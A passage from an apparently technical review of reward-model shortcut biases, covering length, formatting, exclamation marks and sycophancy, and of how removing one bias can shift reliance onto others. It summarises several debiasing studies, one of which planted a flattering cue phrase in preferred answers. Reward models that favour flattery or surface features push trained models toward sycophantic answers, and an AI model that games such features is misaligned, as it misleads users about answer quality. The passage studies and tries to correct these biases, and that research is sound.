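A small example with two correlated shortcuts shows how this can happen. Suppose that in a set of preference pairs, the correct answer wins 82% of the time and the longer answer wins 88% of the time. The longer answer always has more formatting. Apart from their links to the winner, correctness is unrelated to length and formatting. The best additive score then gives correctness a weight of $\ln(0.82/0.18)\approx1.5$ and gives length and formatting a combined weight of $\ln(0.88/0.12)\approx2.0$. The data can't determine how to divide the 2.0 between length and formatting, because the two always occur together. Training that starts from zero and treats them alike gives each a weight of 1.0.

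A developer now adds rewritten pairs in which length no longer predicts the winner, and retrains. The weight for length falls to zero. Formatting still goes with the winner 88% of the time, so its weight rises to 2.0. The table shows how far the correct answer leads in four kinds of new pair, where a negative number means that the wrong answer wins:

| Longer answer | More formatted answer | Lead before the repair | Lead after the repair |
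|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.5 | 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.5 |
| Wrong | Correct | 1.5 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 1.5 | 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.5 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1.5 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.5 | 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.5 − 1.0 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 |

A test for length bias would find none, because length no longer affects the reward model's score. But the model now relies twice as much on formatting and fails on a kind of pair it used to get right. It also does no better than before on the kind of pair it handled worst.

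*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that accuracy can fall in the same way without any increase in reliance. In the paper's model, the shortcuts are independent of each other once the label is known, so each has its own weight and removing one leaves the others unchanged. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1.0, length 1.5 and formatting 1.2. If the correct answer is longer and the wrong one is better formatted, the correct answer leads by 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3. Without length, it trails by 0.2, even though the weight on formatting is still 1.2.

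The two explanations have different consequences. Under Alavi's assumptions, removing a shortcut can hurt particular groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy. In the example above, the worst lead improves from −1.7 to −0.2. Removal can also sometimes stop before every shortcut is gone, because the model gets every group right once the genuine evidence outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. When correlated shortcuts absorb each other's weight, neither the improvement nor this stopping point is guaranteed. Counterfactual edits can tell the two cases apart. If adding formatting to the same answers changes the score more after the length repair than before it, reliance on formatting has grown.

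In simulations that followed the model, Alavi correctly predicted whether each group's accuracy would rise or fall in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. But partial repairs can hide the effect. When only half of the training examples were edited, just 35% of the predicted declines occurred, because the model still relied partly on the shortcuts it was supposed to lose.

Alavi also calculates how many faulty edits a repair can tolerate. An edit is faulty if it changes the correct answer while the old label stays in place. Let $p$ be the reliability of the genuine evidence, and suppose that one shortcut of reliability $\rho$ remains. The model still gets every group right if the share of faulty edits is below

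$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}.$$

With $p=0.9$ and $\rho=0.8$, the limit is 12.5%. If no shortcut remains, 0.5 replaces $\rho$ and the limit rises to 50%. Someone repairing shortcuts one at a time therefore needs the most accurate edits at the start, when the most shortcuts remain.

### Has anyone measured this in language?

There is little evidence on how shortcuts affect one another. Song and colleagues cite the image result in their survey of prompted models and list the question as a topic for future research. *MiMu* (2025), a method for reducing several shortcuts in text and images, also leaves the question open. The paper suggests that a single token may carry information about several shortcuts, which would make them hard to remove separately.

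Shinoda and colleagues come closest to a measurement. They chose five biases in advance: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each bias, they found the neurons in a reward model whose activity correlated most strongly with it, and replaced those neurons' activations with typical values. They then had the edited reward model choose between answers, trained the language model Gemma 2 on those choices and counted the same features in its new answers. For comparison, they repeated the process with two corrections for length only. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character from the score, and the other subtracts an estimate of length's effect on the score.

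| Reward model | Correction | Average length | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 1,538 | 0.50 | 21.2 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 1,194 | 0.66 | 18.3 |
| GRM | Estimated length effect | 1,446 | 0.62 | 20.0 |
| GRM | Five biases together | 1,511 | 0.49 | 20.1 |
| FsfairX | None | 1,612 | 0.24 | 18.6 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 1,346 | 0.24 | 15.3 |
| FsfairX | Estimated length effect | 1,289 | 0.20 | 14.2 |
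| FsfairX | Five biases together | 1,611 | 0.25 | 18.4 |

With GRM, both length-only corrections made answers shorter but increased the number of exclamation marks. This looks like the Whac-A-Mole effect, and correcting all five biases together avoided it. But the increase was only about one extra exclamation mark for every six to eight answers. It was reported without error bars and didn't occur with FsfairX.

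GRM's choices also don't support the obvious explanation. Among pairs that differed in the number of exclamation marks, the uncorrected model preferred the answer with more of them 67.6% of the time. With the length penalty, this fell to 59.0%. The drop may only be because shorter answers tend to contain fewer exclamation marks, in which case it could hide a growing reliance on them. Testing this would require adding exclamation marks to answers of fixed length.

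The joint correction avoided side effects partly because it had a smaller effect overall. It shortened GRM's answers by under 2%, compared with 22% for the length penalty, and barely changed the length of FsfairX's. It also slightly lowered both reward models' accuracy on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, although paragraph count was one of the shortcuts it was meant to correct. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the corrections may interfere with each other, and leave the question to future work.

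Liu, Miao and colleagues' method, BIASREDUCER, also starts from a list of attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For each attribute, it prepares a change to the reward model's final weights. Given a new set of answers, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect the scores and applies the relevant changes, without using data on which answers people preferred. It chooses only among the biases on the list.

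Across five reward models, applying the single highest-ranked change raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by an average of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. Combining several changes raised it by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The combination did better in 14 of 15 comparisons, so the corrections don't usually cancel each other out. Allowing up to six changes instead of two made little difference. These overall accuracy gains don't show whether correcting for length alone increased reliance on another shortcut, such as confidence.

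In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) corrected a single bias chosen in advance, the preference for Markdown formatting. They wrote 500 answers with and without Markdown, looked for SAE features that were consistently more active when Markdown was present, and switched off the top ten. One of these features responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text, but its automatically generated description, "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", doesn't mention them.

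Across six reward models, accuracy changed roughly as it should when a shortcut is removed. It rose by 7.3 points where the wrong answer was better formatted, fell by 5.1 points where the correct answer was better formatted, and fell by only 1.0 point where the formatting was the same.

Applying the features found in one reward model to another was riskier. In the Tulu model, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% where the wrong answer had the better formatting, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% where the correct answer did. Tulu was now more accurate when formatting favoured the wrong answer than when it favoured the correct one, which suggests that the edit had reversed the bias, much as efforts to remove length bias seem to have done in other models. In a separate politeness test, the same kind of edit restored the accuracy lost when wrong answers contained polite phrases. Sun and colleagues did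 not report whether removing the formatting bias made the politeness bias stronger.

RewardExplainer didn't start from a fixed list of shortcuts. After its targeted repair, the Skywork model's accuracy on sycophantic answers fell from 79.5% to 77.1%, while its overall benchmark accuracy rose. Training on general data also lowered the sycophancy score, to 76.2%, so the decline probably came from the extra training rather than from removing other shortcuts.

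A fairly simple direct test would be to add length, formatting, hedging and flattery separately to the same set of answers and record how much each changes the reward model's score. Researchers would then correct the model for length alone and repeat the measurements. This test would still miss growing reliance on a shortcut that nobody thought to measure, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists as a risk of removing the known ones.

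### Recovering the genuine factors instead

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to remove shortcuts together instead of one at a time. They assume that a few hidden factors underlie every prompt and answer, some genuine and some spurious. A reward model trained only on the genuine factors would have no shortcuts to switch between. They prove that the genuine factors can be recovered in two settings.

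In the first setting, the spurious attribute, such as length, is known and measurable. The theorem assumes that the text preserves all the information in the hidden factors, and that changing the attribute changes the distribution of the spurious factors in sufficiently varied ways. Under these assumptions, the factors that are statistically independent of the attribute can be recovered. Counting only these factors as "genuine" is strict. If thorough answers are both better and longer, thoroughness isn't independent of length, so the method would discard thoroughness.

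The second setting uses ratings from several people and needs no named attribute. It assumes that each person's rating is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, plus noise. Suppose one annotator responds to accuracy, clarity, length and formatting, and another to accuracy, clarity and confident tone. The theorem recovers the factors they share, accuracy and clarity, provided that the texts and the annotators' possible weightings vary enough to distinguish all the factors. The opening section explained why examples and labels alone can't identify a shortcut. Here, differences between annotators provide the missing information.

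The shared factors are the genuine ones only if two further conditions hold. Every annotator must respond to every genuine factor, and no spurious factor may influence them all. Both conditions are doubtful for the biases in this section. If one annotator doesn't check facts, accuracy drops out of the shared set, and if every annotator is even slightly impressed by length, length stays in. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor everyone uses would be indistinguishable from a genuine one. Developers would also need to know who made each judgement, so they couldn't pool the judgements into a single list of winners.

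Ng and colleagues ran experiments only with a named shortcut, and have not tested the version that needs no named shortcut on real annotators. In one experiment, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly in the preferred answers during training, then varied how often it marked the preferred answer in testing. Their reward model's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary one and 49% for random scores. In another, the colour and size of shoes were misleading cues to whether a review was positive, and the worst accuracy was 60%, compared with 31%. The method clearly reduced reliance on the planted cues, although 60% to 63% is not far above guessing.
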